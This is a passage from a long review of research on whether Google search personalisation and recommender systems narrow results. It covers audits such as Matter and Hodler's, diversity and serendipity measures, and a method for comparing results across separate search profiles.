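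The study later appeared in an economics journal as *Web Search Personalization during the US 2020 Election* (Matter and Hodler, 2025). Its online appendix (Matter and Hodler, 2024) gives the effect sizes. The study had three main findings.

Users got different results. The average Jaccard index between two users was 0.58, or about six shared sites out of eight. Timing does not explain the difference, because even searches less than 36 seconds apart had an average rank-biased overlap of only 0.61. But the study had no control pair, because every user had its own fingerprint and set of favourites. The 0.58 therefore reflects history, city, device and chance together.

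**Google favoured sites the user had already visited.** On average, the first page of results included about two of the user's favourite sites. Compared with users who had made 50 visits or fewer to their favourites, users with 51–100 visits had 0.15 more favourites on the page, those with 101–150 had 0.43 more, and those with more than 150 had 0.56 more. Months of consistent browsing therefore added about half a link to the page. The evidence that browsing history also moved favourites up the page was weaker.

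This effect contradicts an earlier finding by Hannák and colleagues that clicking on a favourite news site for 30 days did not raise its rank. The length of their experiment alone probably does not explain the difference, because their accounts ran 24 news searches a day. Google may have changed between 2013 and 2020, or direct visits to a site may affect its rank more than clicks on search results. The later study cannot separate the effects of visits and clicks, because its partisan users also typed the names of their favourite sites into Google and clicked on the first result. Google could have used a cookie to learn their favourites from those clicks alone.

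**Results leaned towards the politics of the user's city, but not towards the user's own.** The researchers scored each page of results from −100 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative). Scores for users with Republican habits and users with Democratic habits differed by 0.10 points, which is indistinguishable from chance. Scores for Republican and Democratic cities differed by 0.96 points, mainly because of local news sites, which Google shows to people nearby. The difference between cities was 4.31 points for local news sites and 0.59 points for national ones, and the national difference was also indistinguishable from chance.

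Matter and Hodler describe the evidence for a difference between cities as strong, which refers to how reliably the difference appeared. The difference was small, at 0.96 points, or less than half a percent of the scale.

The boost for favourite sites did not make partisan users' results more partisan, because most of the partisan favourites were too obscure to reach the first page with or without it. The sites that gained most from earlier visits included the New York Times, the Washington Post and Wikipedia. Fox News got one of the smallest boosts of the 20 sites examined, but it also appeared in the results only about a tenth as often as CNN. Someone whose favourites are large, well-known sites with a clear political leaning might therefore see more partisan results than these simulated users did.

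### Studies that found more tailoring

Le, Maragh and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Political Personalization of Google News Search*, studied Google's news search rather than its ordinary results. *Digital Gatekeeping* counts their work among the studies suggesting that a user's political leaning can affect the slant of the results, especially in top news listings. Matter and colleagues also found a larger boost for familiar sites in the "Top Stories" box than among ordinary links. Their finding is hard to reconcile with a 2018 draft blog post in which Google said that personalisation never affects that box. News results may be easier to personalise because many outlets publish nearly interchangeable reports of the same event.

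*Digital Gatekeeping* reports a spring 2024 test with simulated users in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. The users first differed only in location, then also in browser language, and finally also in browsing history. To build a history, each user visited 20 news pages, either about the Israel-Palestine conflict or about subjects such as sport and recipes. Adding histories made the results differ more on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, but the increase was statistically significant only on Google. None of the users had a Google account.

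The main comparison was between users who differed in country, language and history and users who were alike in all three, so it cannot isolate the effect of history. The estimated effect of a history of only 20 page visits therefore depends on the increase from one experiment to the next. Timing is a less likely explanation for that increase, because the researchers repeated the searches without histories at three different times and found no trend.

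The test also does not show that results matched anyone's opinions, because the two kinds of history differed in subject rather than in which side they favoured. The researchers compared the political slant of the results only between countries.

*Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* (2024) reports that people with a "pro-life" stance were more likely to get results from right-leaning news sources when they searched about abortion. The researchers concluded that search history contributed to the differences between people with opposing attitudes, but they also found that participants' attitudes influenced how they worded their queries. If one person searches for "abortion rights" and another for "unborn babies", their results will differ even if Google uses neither person's history. The overall difference between the two groups is therefore not a measure of personalisation.

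Query wording also mattered in an audit of Google and Bing around the 2024 US election, which Mykola Makhortykh presented at a conference in June 2026. *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the audit used 60 to 120 simulated users in several American locations and collected about 305,000 results. Queries about Republican subjects returned more right-leaning sources, and queries about Democratic subjects returned more left-leaning ones. Query wording influenced the results more than any factor on the search engine's side, except in Google's news block, where right-leaning sources were less visible.

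### Why the studies disagree

Some studies that seem to disagree found similar overlap between users' results. Krafft and colleagues, whose study is best known for finding almost no personalisation, wrote that two users typically shared about six links out of nine, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.5. Matter and colleagues reported substantial differences, but their index was 0.58, which means slightly more overlap.

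The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Matter and colleagues compared whole sites and so counted two different New York Times articles as a match. Comparing individual links would have given them a lower figure. The two teams differ mainly in how they interpreted their results. Krafft and colleagues treated the unshared links as an upper limit on personalisation and saw the number fall as they narrowed the location. Matter and colleagues estimated that history contributed about half a link.

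Other disagreements come from the way the studies were designed:

| Study | Results collected | Histories | Signed in to Google | Location | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krafft and colleagues | 2017 | Real | Not controlled | Germany, then Berlin only | Room for under two links in nine for most politicians |
| Robertson and colleagues | 2017 | Real | Some users | Same computer | Low personalisation, 19.3% higher when signed in |
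| Nechushtai and colleagues | 2019 | Real | All users | Compared by region | Top sources much the same for everyone |
| Matter and colleagues | 2020–21 | Simulated, over months | None | Six users in each city | About half a familiar site more per page |
| Bruns and colleagues | 2021–22 | Real | Not controlled | Australia | Similarity of 0.91 for one politician's name |
| *Digital Gatekeeping* | 2024 | Simulated, 20 pages | None | Four countries | More difference on Google with a history |

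The choice of query probably matters most. A trending news query may have dozens of recent articles that are about equally relevant, which gives a profile more room to affect the results than a search for a politician's name does. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, results varied more for queries about the conflict than for general ones such as "how to tie a tie". However, changing news also increases the differences that arise by chance, so a control pair is more important in studies of topical queries.

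Signing in gives Google a longer and more reliable record than a cookie does, so tests with simulated users who never signed in may underestimate how much ten years of history changes a person's results. Evidence from real accounts suggests the underestimate is modest for political queries, since Robertson and colleagues found only a 19.3% increase and Nechushtai and colleagues found similar sources at the top.

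Volunteers' real search histories are rich, but researchers usually don't know what is in them, so they cannot tell whether two volunteers with similar results had similar histories. Researchers know every visit in a simulated history, but these histories contain far fewer visits than real ones.

Differences in location can make search history seem to affect results more than it does. Robertson and colleagues controlled for location best, by running both windows on one computer. Matter and colleagues could separate the effects of location and history because users with different habits shared a city. They found that the city affected the political slant of the results, but the users' habits did not.

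Finally, the studies cover different years, and the newest results here date from 2024. Google keeps changing its search engine and has changed its personalisation settings since then, so the older figures may no longer hold. Someone who wants to know how their own account behaves now has to test it.

### Which parts of the claim have support

The first part of the filter bubble claim, that users who type the same query get different results, is true but easily exaggerated. All of these studies found some differences, but most users had most of their results in common, and some of the differences came from location or chance.

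Support is mixed for the second part, that the differences follow a user's interests or views. Matter and colleagues showed that results follow browsing habits to a small extent. Evidence that results follow political views comes mainly from Le and colleagues, for news search, and from the abortion study, where the wording of the queries makes the findings harder to interpret. The simulated voters' results did not lean towards their politics, and Nechushtai and colleagues found that people of different politics got similar top sources. Scientific American's *People, Not Google’s Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan ‘Bubbles’ Online* describes a study in *Nature* which found that Google did not return disproportionately partisan results, although polarised users tended to click on partisan links.

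None of these comparisons settles the third part, that each user sees a narrower range as a result, because they measure how similar two users' pages are, not how varied each page is. Two pages that share only six of eight sites may each be as varied as the baseline, and two that share all eight may be equally narrow. The boost for familiar sites is the most relevant finding, but its effect on variety depends on which result the familiar site displaces. A familiar newspaper might replace an unfamiliar one with the same view, or the only result with a different view.

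The fourth part is the effect on what people know or believe. *Digital Gatekeeping* cites research in which small ranking changes favouring one candidate shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20%. This shows that rankings can influence people, but not that search histories produce such rankings. The simulated voters' histories gave them about one more familiar site for every two pages of results, with no measurable lean towards their own side.

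## How to measure diversity and serendipity

The overlap between two pages does not show how varied either one is, so to find out whether a profile narrows the results, a tester has to score each page for variety and compare the scores. In an invented example, someone who often reads about investments searches for "BP" and gets eight results about the company's shares and two about an oil spill. The baseline page has five of each, and six results appear on both pages.

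### Sources, entropy and dissimilarity

The simplest diversity score is the number of distinct sources. If the baseline page has two results from each of five websites, it has five sources. If the user's page has three results from one website, two from each of two others and one from each of three more, it has six. This score ignores how the results are divided among the sources, so a page with nine results from one site and one from another scores the same as a page with five from each.

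Entropy takes the proportions into account:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the results that come from one source, p₂ the share from another, and so on. Entropy is 0 when every result comes from the same source. For a given number of sources, it is highest when they all supply equal shares. The baseline page scores 2.32 and the user's page 2.45.

The same formula works for subjects or viewpoints, once someone has sorted the results into categories. The baseline page, split equally between two subjects, scores 1, while the user's page scores 0.72. The profile has made the page slightly more varied in its sources but clearly less varied in its subjects. A claim that personalisation reduces diversity is therefore unclear unless it specifies the kind of diversity.

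Entropy also treats all categories as equally far apart, although an article about BP's share price has more in common with one about its dividend than with one about oiled seabirds. Average dissimilarity avoids this by comparing the results in pairs:

average dissimilarity = total dissimilarity of all pairs / number of pairs

Ten results make 45 pairs. If a pair scores 1 when the subjects differ and 0 when they match, the baseline page has 25 differing pairs and an average score of 0.56. The user's page has 16 and an average of 0.36. In practice, software usually compares the texts and gives each pair a value between 0 and 1.

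None of these measures depends on the quality of the results, so ten pages picked at random from the whole web would probably score higher on all of them than any sensible page of results.

### From novelty to serendipity

Serendipity requires a result to be useful as well as unexpected. *Can Large Language Models Assess Serendipity in Recommender Systems?* (2024) cites a common way to score a list:

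serendipity = number of results that are both unexpected and useful / number of results

In a search test, a result can count as "unexpected" if it is not in the baseline. Four of the ten results on the user's page are not in the baseline, so the page's novelty is 0.4. Suppose the user finds three of the four worthless but is glad to learn from the fourth that their pension fund holds BP shares. The page's serendipity is then 1/10, or 0.1.

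| Measure | Baseline page | User's page |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct sources | 5 | 6 |
| Entropy over sources | 2.32 | 2.45 |
| Entropy over subjects | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Average dissimilarity by subject | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Novelty | 0 | 0.4 |
| Serendipity | 0 | 0.1 |

All four new results are about shares, so the profile narrowed the range of subjects but still produced a lucky find. A search engine could also restore the balance of subjects without producing a lucky find, for example by adding three more reports on the spill that the user had already seen on television.

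The baseline is a crude substitute for what the user would have found anyway. *Limits to Surprise in Recommender Systems* (2018) quotes a widely used definition in which a serendipitous recommendation is "a surprisingly interesting item he might not have otherwise discovered". The baseline page in the table scores 0 for serendipity by definition, even if half its results surprised the user.

In *SPADE*, Vente, Peirsman and colleagues (2026) trace the formula to work by Murakami and by Ge, who counted a recommendation as unexpected if a simple system would not have made it. Vente and colleagues object that the score depends on which simple system the researcher picks. A system that recommends whatever is popular makes every obscure item look unexpected, including items much like those the user always chooses.

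The problem is worse in search. When Matter and colleagues compared simulated voters, the clearest effect of a browsing history was to bring up sites the user already knew. A page from the user's favourite newspaper counts as unexpected if it is missing from the baseline, and if the user then clicks on it, the formula may count it as serendipitous. A tester can avoid this by also excluding sites in the user's history. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that "novelty" usually means that the user is unfamiliar with the item, which is a stricter condition than absence from a baseline.

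SPADE, Vente and colleagues' measure, places every item on a chart of popularity against similarity to the user's past choices. It scores an item by its distance from the line of items that no other item beats on both popularity and similarity. It counts only recommendations that the user is known to have chosen. For one user who mostly watched dramas, crime films and thrillers, the obscure science-fiction film *Retroactive* lay far from the line. This deals with the choice of baseline, but distance from the line cannot show whether the film surprised the user.

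### When a formula replaces the person

Whether a find was lucky depends on what the person knew, wanted and expected, so the obvious method is to ask them. Researchers have asked quite different questions, yet all reported their results as being about "serendipity". *The Serendiptionnaire* (Binst and Smets, 2026) reports that the questionnaire used most in studies of recommender systems has no question about serendipity and uses two about novelty instead. Other researchers asked how surprising and how interesting an item was, or whether the person could have found it alone.

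Binst and Smets define serendipity as a fortuitous encounter with content that is refreshing and enriching. Content can be refreshing without being new, such as a song that takes the listener back to childhood, so a formula that counts only new content would miss it. They tested their questions on 27 people in three rounds, revising the wording until people understood it as intended. The participants were browsing services such as Instagram, YouTube and Spotify. Anyone adapting the questions to search would need to test them again, because people who search have usually set out to find something.

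Large companies can't interview millions of users, so they count clicks. *A Survey of Recommender System Techniques and the Ecommerce Domain* (2022) gives a formula that multiplies unexpectedness by relevance, with relevance set to 1 if the user interacted with the item and 0 if not. But people click before they have read the page, so a misleading headline can attract clicks. A useful summary on the results page may also make a click unnecessary.

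In *Bursting Filter Bubble*, Xi, Weng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to suggest products that shoppers on the large shopping app Taobao would like but not expect. They defined a serendipitous item as one that the user clicked and whose category the app had not shown that user on the last ten days they visited. For the live tests, they dropped the click requirement and also counted items from a new brand or seller.

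In a two-week test, the share of such items among those shown rose from 18.33% to 24.03%, and clicks on them rose by 29.56%. Total purchases fell by 0.71%. In a separate four-month comparison with a group of users who got no serendipity features, total purchases were 0.98% higher, and 3.04% more users scrolled past 200 items.

The results are solid on variety and sales, and they suggest that a company need not lose money by showing people more varied products. They are weak evidence of serendipity, because someone who buys cat food once a month could go ten days without seeing any and not be surprised when it reappeared. Human annotators helped label the model's training data, but the live tests did not include the shoppers' own judgments.

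In a test on the Dutch news site NU.nl, researchers did ask readers, and their answers did not match the formula. Verachtert, Falk and Bauer (2026), in *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates*, divided the site's users into four groups for two weeks in January 2025. In the most successful version, the software selected twice as many articles as it needed and repeatedly removed the one most similar to the rest. Average similarity within a list fell from 0.17 to 0.11, and the click rate rose from 11.61% to 11.91%.

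In March the team asked readers of a personalised page to rate two statements, using the diversified lists in one week and the ordinary lists in the next. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers rated the diversified lists higher for relevance (3.69 against 3.38) but slightly lower for variety (3.48 against 3.67), although the difference in variety could be due to chance. Only about 1.5% of those asked replied, and the two weeks had different news. Still, if a fall of a third in measured similarity had been obvious to readers, some sign of it should have appeared in the ratings. The ordinary lists may already have been too dissimilar for anyone to notice the change.

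Another group in the January test got lists that rotated through the site's six broad topics. Most of these lists covered five topics in five articles, compared with two in the ordinary lists, yet the click rate fell to 10.74%. Forcing more topics into a list can therefore raise its diversity score by adding articles that few people want.

### Two experiments on serendipity in search

*From X-Rays to Silly Putty via Uranus* (André, Teevan and Dumais, 2009) provides the most direct evidence on whether personalised search reduces serendipity. Its 36 participants, all Microsoft employees, supplied 92 queries from their own searches or current needs. For each query, the participant saw 25 results in random order, every second one of the top 50 from Live Search, then Microsoft's search engine, and rated each separately for relevance to the query and for interest.

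The software also gave each result a personal score for how closely it resembled the documents, emails and web pages on the participant's computer and the sites in their browsing history and bookmarks. The table shows how many of the 2,300 results fell into each group, with the average personal score in brackets.

| | Very interesting | Partially interesting | Not interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 288 (0.13) | 174 (0.08) | 32 (0.07) |
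| Partially relevant | 77 (0.11) | 318 (0.08) | 204 (0.07) |
| Not relevant | 16 (0.10) | 82 (0.06) | 1,109 (0.06) |

André and colleagues called a result potentially serendipitous if it was at least partially interesting but not very relevant. They found 493 such results, which is 21% of the total and about five per query. This count is generous, since most of the 493 were only partially relevant and only partially interesting. Only 93 results, or 4%, were very interesting but not very relevant.

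Interesting results that strayed from the query did not have low personal scores, so there was no sign that a personalised ranking would push them down and destroy serendipity. Among results of equal relevance, the very interesting ones had the highest scores. The researchers concluded that personalisation seems to pick out interesting results as well as relevant ones.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody saw a page ranked by personal score, and the highest-scoring group of irrelevant results contained only 16 items. The main weakness is that participants rated interest, not surprise. André and colleagues found past browsing especially important in identifying interesting results, but some of those results may have come from sites the participants already knew, in which case a high score would indicate familiarity. The ratings were also not entirely stable, as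 one participant later said he would change some of his.

The study also used Live Search's logs to calculate the entropy of the clicks on each query, which is high when different people click on different results. Among the 26 queries with enough clicks, those with higher entropy tended to have more potentially serendipitous results (a correlation of 0.43). This suggests that a tester looking for serendipity should prefer queries that people use for many purposes.

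Search results with the potential for serendipity do not always lead to discovery. André and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers planted a result useful for the participants' coursework among the results of an unrelated search. Nine of the ten participants noticed it, but none opened it.

In *Exploring Opportunities to Facilitate Serendipity in Search*, Rahman and Wilson (2015) tried to turn the potential for serendipity into actual discoveries. They built Feegli, a search engine that showed Google's results in their original order and highlighted words that matched a user's Facebook "likes" or other stated interests. Fourteen people, recruited mainly from the University of Nottingham, used it as their main search engine for about a week in spring 2014 and kept a diary.

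They ran 506 queries and got 5,380 results, of which Feegli highlighted 445. They clicked on 57 of the highlighted results and gave their main reason for each click in a pop-up. The highlighting was the main reason for 13 clicks (22.8%), or about 3% of all highlighted results.

A few of the discoveries mattered. One participant opened a highlighted paper ranked seventh and found a comparison of ways to modulate radio signals, which led them to change the design of a mobile communication system. Another was browsing for new clothing brands and learned that the actress Eva Mendes had one, which was nice to know but of doubtful value. A third ignored the highlights because the site they wanted was already near the top.

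Rahman and Wilson had no control group, arguing that serendipity is too personal for two groups to be comparable. They could have compared each person with themselves by highlighting a random half of the matches and checking whether people opened those more often. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how many of the finds would have happened anyway. Rahman and Wilson also asked participants to record serendipitous experiences in a diary every day, which may have encouraged them to see some.

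Feegli shows that a profile can point users to surprising results without hiding any others. One user's interests drew their attention to the result in seventh place, although a search engine that personalised its results using the same interests might keep returning similar ones.

### Whether profiles narrow recommendations

Recommender systems have no query to limit their results, so narrowing should be easier to find there than in search. In *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018) looked for it at the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*. They simulated the three articles that each of several algorithms would recommend alongside each of 1,000 articles, and compared these with the newspaper editors' choices and with random selection. Two of the algorithms used the reading histories of 500 real users.

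The differences were mostly small. The editors' recommendations were not especially diverse, and often came from the same section. The least varied topics came from an algorithm that recommended what other readers of the same article had read. When the algorithm matched users on everything they had read, it produced the most varied topics. It scored higher than even random selection on entropy and on Rao's quadratic entropy, a related measure that also accounts for how far apart the categories are.

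Using a person's reading history can increase diversity because an article has one main topic, while a person's reading usually covers several. The result also depends on how diversity is measured. The main comparison measured how far each recommendation was from the article on the screen. If a football fan opened an article about tax and the system recommended three about football, it would score well for diversity while giving the fan more of what they usually read.

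Möller and colleagues did not study viewpoints, and a single newspaper could hardly have provided a range of them. Their simulation also did not run over time, so it could not detect a loop in which recommendations change what people read and their reading then changes the recommendations. They warn that such a loop could shrink rarely read topics.

*Bursting Filter Bubbles With Serendipity* (Simes, 2016), a master's thesis from Delft, tested serendipitous recommendations in one large experiment on a live site. The recommendations partly reduced the filter bubble effect. Simes concluded that users were more responsible for their bubbles than the algorithms were. People who spent more time on the site were less likely to be in a bubble. If users do most of the narrowing, adding variety to what they see has a limited effect, because they still choose what to open.

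Some users want variety. In Lin, Trilling and colleagues' *Surprise me!* (2025), 118 Dutch people used a news app that showed nine articles per page, with the middle one hidden in a "surprise box". The hidden article was always random. The other eight were also random for some users, but for the rest, the personalised group, they resembled articles the user had clicked on before. The box's share of clicks was 11 percentage points higher in the personalised group, where almost everyone complained of monotony.

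The box gave people unexpected articles, but not necessarily ones they valued. In the group where every article was random, users rated articles from the box about 0.6 points lower for relevance on a scale from 0 to 5, probably because they could read the headlines of the other articles and skip the dull ones. Someone who opens pages at random to escape a bubble can also expect them to be more surprising but less relevant.

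Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2023) reviewed 34 studies in *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* and "confidently" concluded that filter bubbles exist. Their table gives that conclusion much less support. It lists four studies that found a bubble by experiment, two that found none, and 27 that assumed one, usually to propose a remedy. The totals in the text are somewhat different, with three experiments finding a bubble.

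The selection rules made this outcome more likely. Papers qualified if they proposed a solution to filter bubbles, and the reviewers excluded papers that compared recommendation techniques, the kind of study Möller and colleagues ran. Counting how many papers assume something doesn't show that it is true, and a four-to-two split among experiments is very little to base a conclusion on.

### Whether people who search see more varied news

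All these studies examined lists of results or recommendations. *Automated Serendipity* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2018) started instead from people's overall news habits, using an early 2017 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the UK, the US, Germany and Spain. Respondents ticked which of around 30 online news sources they had used in the past week, and said whether they had found news by typing a keyword about a story into a search engine.

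The researchers distinguished three things: how many sources a person used, whether they included at least one on the left and one on the right (which the researchers called diversity), and how evenly they were split between the two sides (balance). They classed an outlet as left- or right-leaning by comparing its audience's politics with the national average.

People who searched for news used more sources in all four countries. In the UK and Germany, just under half of them used sources from both sides, compared with 25% of other people. Their balance was also better there, with about three sources from the side they favoured to one from the other, compared with six to one for other people. Fletcher and Nielsen had expected searchers to be less balanced because of personalisation. After they matched the two groups on age, education, interest in news and other characteristics, searchers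 still used more sources and had more diversity in every country, and had better balance in every country except the US.

They called this effect "automated serendipity", meaning that algorithms lead people to sources they would not otherwise have used. The survey had no questions about whether people were surprised or found the articles valuable, so it measured variety of sources and not serendipity in the usual sense. The three measures also overlap. Anyone who uses more sources is more likely to use some from both sides by chance, and the analysis of diversity was not adjusted for the number of sources.

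A survey taken at one time cannot establish cause either. Curious people may both search more and read more widely, and matching on stated interest in news removes only part of that difference. Google was one of the survey's 14 funders, though the researchers say that funders had no part in the analysis and did not see the work before publication.

The larger difficulty for someone worried about their profile is that Fletcher and Nielsen compared people who search for news with people who don't. Both personalised and unpersonalised search could widen a person's reading compared with visiting one favourite site, so this comparison doesn't isolate the profile's effect. The findings are a good reason to keep searching, but to learn whether the profile makes those searches narrower than they could be, a user has to compare results from different profiles and score each page.

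## How to search through several separate profiles, and what it adds

Running a query through several profiles is easy once they exist, but building them takes weeks, and most of the results from each profile may repeat those from the previous one. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how many results are new and whether the user could have found them more easily another way.

### Setting up the profiles

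An everyday account can serve as the first profile, since it already has a long history. The remaining steps are:

1. Create a second account and use it only in its own browser, or in a separate user profile within Chrome, so that the two accounts share neither cookies nor history.
2. Switch on search history and personalised recommendations in both accounts. Otherwise the second will have nothing to personalise from.
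3. Give the second account a different history. Choose subjects and sites that the first account lacks, then search, click and read there for several weeks. One evening of browsing is unlikely to be enough, since even months of it had only a small effect for the simulated voters of 2020.
4. Open a third browser on the same network, with no account and no history. Its results are the baseline.
5. Wait at least 11 minutes after the last search, then send the same query, word for word, from all three browsers at the same moment.
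6. Save every page before opening any result, because a click adds to the history.
7. Sort the results into those that both accounts returned and those that only one did, and mark the ones that are also in the baseline. Then look for the second account's new results further down the first account's list.

The last step shows whether the second profile found something the first could not, or only something on the first profile's next page of results. A fourth browser, also without a history, would complete a control pair.

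### Kant, Nietzsche and Foucault as Google users

In an early trial of this kind, Martin Feuz, Matthew Fuller and Felix Stalder opened Google accounts for Immanuel Kant, Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault (*Personal Web searching in the age of semantic capitalism*, 2011). They trained each account by searching for terms from the indexes of the philosopher's books, such as "power", "morality" and "will" for Nietzsche. According to Ridgway's doctoral thesis *Re:search* (2021), the thousands of searches all came from one server in London. The researchers then compared each account's results for a set of test queries with those of an anonymous user who had Google's Web History service turned off.

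The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman summarised the findings in a blog review, *In Soviet Russia, Google Researches You!* For some profiles, half of the queries returned personalised results. In some cases, 64% of the results differed from the anonymous user's in content or rank.

Feuz had presented early findings at a conference in Amsterdam in November 2009. The Institute of Network Cultures, a research centre in the city, reported that personalised results appeared as early as the first training session. They were infrequent for Foucault and Kant, and frequent for Nietzsche only because of a technical glitch. The report also said that after 3,000 queries, more than half of the results were personalised. That is a stronger claim than Zuckerman's "half of the queries", because a query counts as personalised if even one of its results changes.

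The researchers also checked where the new results in a profile's top ten ranked for the anonymous user. Zuckerman reports that 37% came from the second page, 7% from ranks 100 to 1,000, and 13% from beyond rank 1,000. The remaining 43% presumably came from the third to the tenth page. The researchers concluded that personalisation did not reach deep into the web. But Zuckerman found the 13% "downright remarkable", because he had expected Google's ranking to resist such large jumps. He was encouraged that a profile might occasionally bring up an obscure page.

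Zuckerman was less sure that the experiment had isolated personalisation. Searching only from central London held location constant, but Google might have used other clues, such as the time of day. Personalisation also rose sharply in some sessions for no obvious reason, once to three times its level in the others. Zuckerman suspected that Google was testing different results on the accounts, or varying its results to hide how it ranked pages. He also asked whether the anonymous user's results had stayed the same throughout. If they had not, some of the apparent personalisation could be noise.

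Feuz replied in the comments that he had checked the anonymous results and found them highly consistent in content and order. They varied mostly towards the bottom, for queries such as "video" and "travel" where new pages appear all the time. He added that a more natural search history might lead to even more personalisation, because the philosophers' queries were so idiosyncratic.

This answers the question about the anonymous user but leaves doubt about the results from the trained accounts. If Google was running tests on account holders, the anonymous page could have stayed stable while the philosophers' pages changed for reasons unrelated to their reading. Comparing the Kant account with a second one that had an identical history would have revealed this. When Hannák and colleagues later used identical copies of accounts, histories made no measurable difference, but logging in reordered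 the results. The 64% figure includes changes of rank, so some of it could come from simply having an account.

The lack of a duplicate profile matters most for the boldest conclusion. All three philosopher profiles got personalised results for some queries unrelated to their histories. The researchers inferred that Google was assigning users to statistical groups and showing them what it expected those groups to want. They warn of a "subtle homogenisation" in a passage that Ridgway quotes. But changes unrelated to a history would also be expected if the history wasn't causing them. Two identical Kant profiles could have separated these explanations, because group profiling would give both the same unexpected results, while chance would usually give them different ones.

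Feuz also let the public search through such profiles. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Google Personal Search put to work for you!* announced his website Perspectoma, which offered profiles of the three philosophers plus "Wiener" and "Latour", again trained on the indexes of their books. Each profile had about as many queries as an average person makes in two years. For any search, the site showed the anonymous user's results next to the results that only the profile received. It marked shared results in green if they had the same rank and in blue if they did not.

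Perspectoma's users did not have to spend weeks training profiles, and the tool compared the results for them. But it offered only the points of view of five intellectuals, so a person searching for "BP" could not see what an investor or a fisherman would get. Feuz himself said in his talk that personalisation seemed unable to lift "less dominant voices" from deep in the results and mostly swapped in a few results from page two.

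### Counting the new results

The number of distinct results on two pages is:

distinct results = results on page A + results on page B − results on both

Two pages of eight results that share six contain 8 + 8 − 6 = 10 distinct results. The result pages of the simulated voters of 2020 overlapped by about this much. The second profile adds two results, as many as the user would get by reading two places further down the first list.

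| What the user reads | Entries on the pages | Distinct results |
|---|---|---|
| First eight results from one profile | 8 | 8 |
| First ten results from one profile | 10 | 10 |
| First eight from each of two profiles, six shared | 16 | 10 |
| First 16 results from one profile | 16 | 16 |

Reading further down the first profile's list gives at least as many new results as reading the same number of entries from a second profile's list, because every further entry in the first list is new and some of the second profile's may be duplicates. Software that hides the duplicates, or colours them as Perspectoma did, saves reading but doesn't add any results.

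A third profile may add even less. If it also shares six of its eight results with each of the other two, it adds at most two new results, and it adds none if the first two profiles already returned all eight between them.

A second profile is more useful than reading further down the first list only if its new results are ranked far down it. If the philosophers' rates had applied, about a third of the new results would have been on page two, one click away. But a profile that produced two new results per query would have brought up one from beyond rank 1,000 in about one query in four, and nobody would find that result by scrolling. Google may not even list that many results. When Ridgway searched for "post-digital" in 2015, the list ended at page 87.

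Those rates are old, and they may include noise because there was no control pair. The estimate from the simulated voters is less encouraging, since history accounted for only about half a link per page. The results that rose were from sites the profile had already visited, so someone who builds a second profile by reading *The Economist* for a month may see *The Economist*, which they already know, ranked higher.

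Searching through separate profiles is most promising for ambiguous queries. A musician who searches for "bass" may have to scroll a long way to reach results about the fish, while an angling profile might put several at the top. A single mixed profile would have to fit both meanings on one page. But the musician could also type "bass fishing", so the second profile is most useful to people who don't know which word to add, and they are also the most likely to be surprised by the results.

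### Comparing a profile with an anonymous search

Comparing an everyday account with a search that has no history is quicker than building a second profile. Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019), in *You can't see what you can't see*, came closest to measuring what this comparison adds for the user. They asked 30 public officials in New Zealand to run two searches on their work computers, one they had made before and one new to them. At the same time, the researchers ran the same searches on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no search history, and on Startpage, which passes on Google's results without identifying the user. They opened Startpage through Tor, a network that hides the user's internet address by relaying traffic through several other computers.

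The officials rated the top ten results from each search as relevant, maybe relevant or not relevant. Relevant results missing from the work computer's page came to 6–7% with the virtual machine and 17–20% with Startpage and Tor. The paper's main claim is that personalisation may hide up to 20% of relevant information.

The lower figures are the better guide to the effect of a history. Google could still tell which country the virtual machine was in, so its location roughly matched the work computer's. Tor can make a user appear to be in another country, and Startpage may not return exactly what Google would. The Startpage results were also much less like the work computer's, with a rank-biased overlap below 0.4 however heavily the top ranks were weighted, while the virtual machine's reached almost 0.8.

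On a page of ten results, 6–7% is less than one result. Even that is uncertain, because the study had no second virtual machine to measure chance differences, and when the same link appeared in two lists, the officials rated it differently 16–20% of the time. Still, the study asked the right people, since only the officials knew what would help in their work. It did not ask them whether any of the missing results were surprising.

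Renée Ridgway, an artist and researcher, looked for "the serendipity of finding alternative results". Her *Against a personalisation of the self* describes searches she ran on two computers in her office at Copenhagen Business School in October and November 2015. She let Google personalise results without restriction on an Apple laptop, and used the Tor browser on a second-hand PC. Both computers shared a router, and she ran each search on both within the same hour. Her 15 search terms, such as "Anthropocene", "Post Internet" and "Creative Industries", came from contemporary art and digital culture.

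Ridgway saved many pages of search results from two computers by hand, until Google flagged her as a possible bot. A designer then coloured green the links that both computers had returned and left the others white. The two lists were never the same. Each included links that the other lacked, and the shared links appeared in a different order. Ridgway concluded that Tor offers relevant results without the personalisation.

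The two set-ups returned different pages, but they differed in too many ways to attribute the difference to search history. Tor hid Ridgway's location, while Google could see that she was in Denmark. This mattered for terms beginning with "post", which also brought up many links about Danish postal services. She discovered only later that the Tor browser had changed its default search engine that March from Startpage to Disconnect, which passed on Google's results but inserted advertisements, altering the number of results per page. Ridgway acknowledges these problems and calls the work a "small data" experiment. She counted links but did not rate them, so her white links show where she might have made a lucky find, but not whether she did.

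Ridgway also points out that an anonymous search is not necessarily neutral. A website can recognise the addresses where Tor traffic leaves the network, so it may group her with strangers as a "Tor user".

A fully simulated trial removes some of these confounding differences. In *Personalised Filter Bias with Google and DuckDuckGo*, Akbar, Caton and Bierig (2023) kept the internet address constant and waited 15 minutes between searches. In Dublin in the summer of 2020, their software ran 20 queries about news, health, sport and science, first with cookies enabled and then clearing them after every query. On average, 37% of the links on Google's first page differed between the two conditions, as did about 20% of those on DuckDuckGo's.

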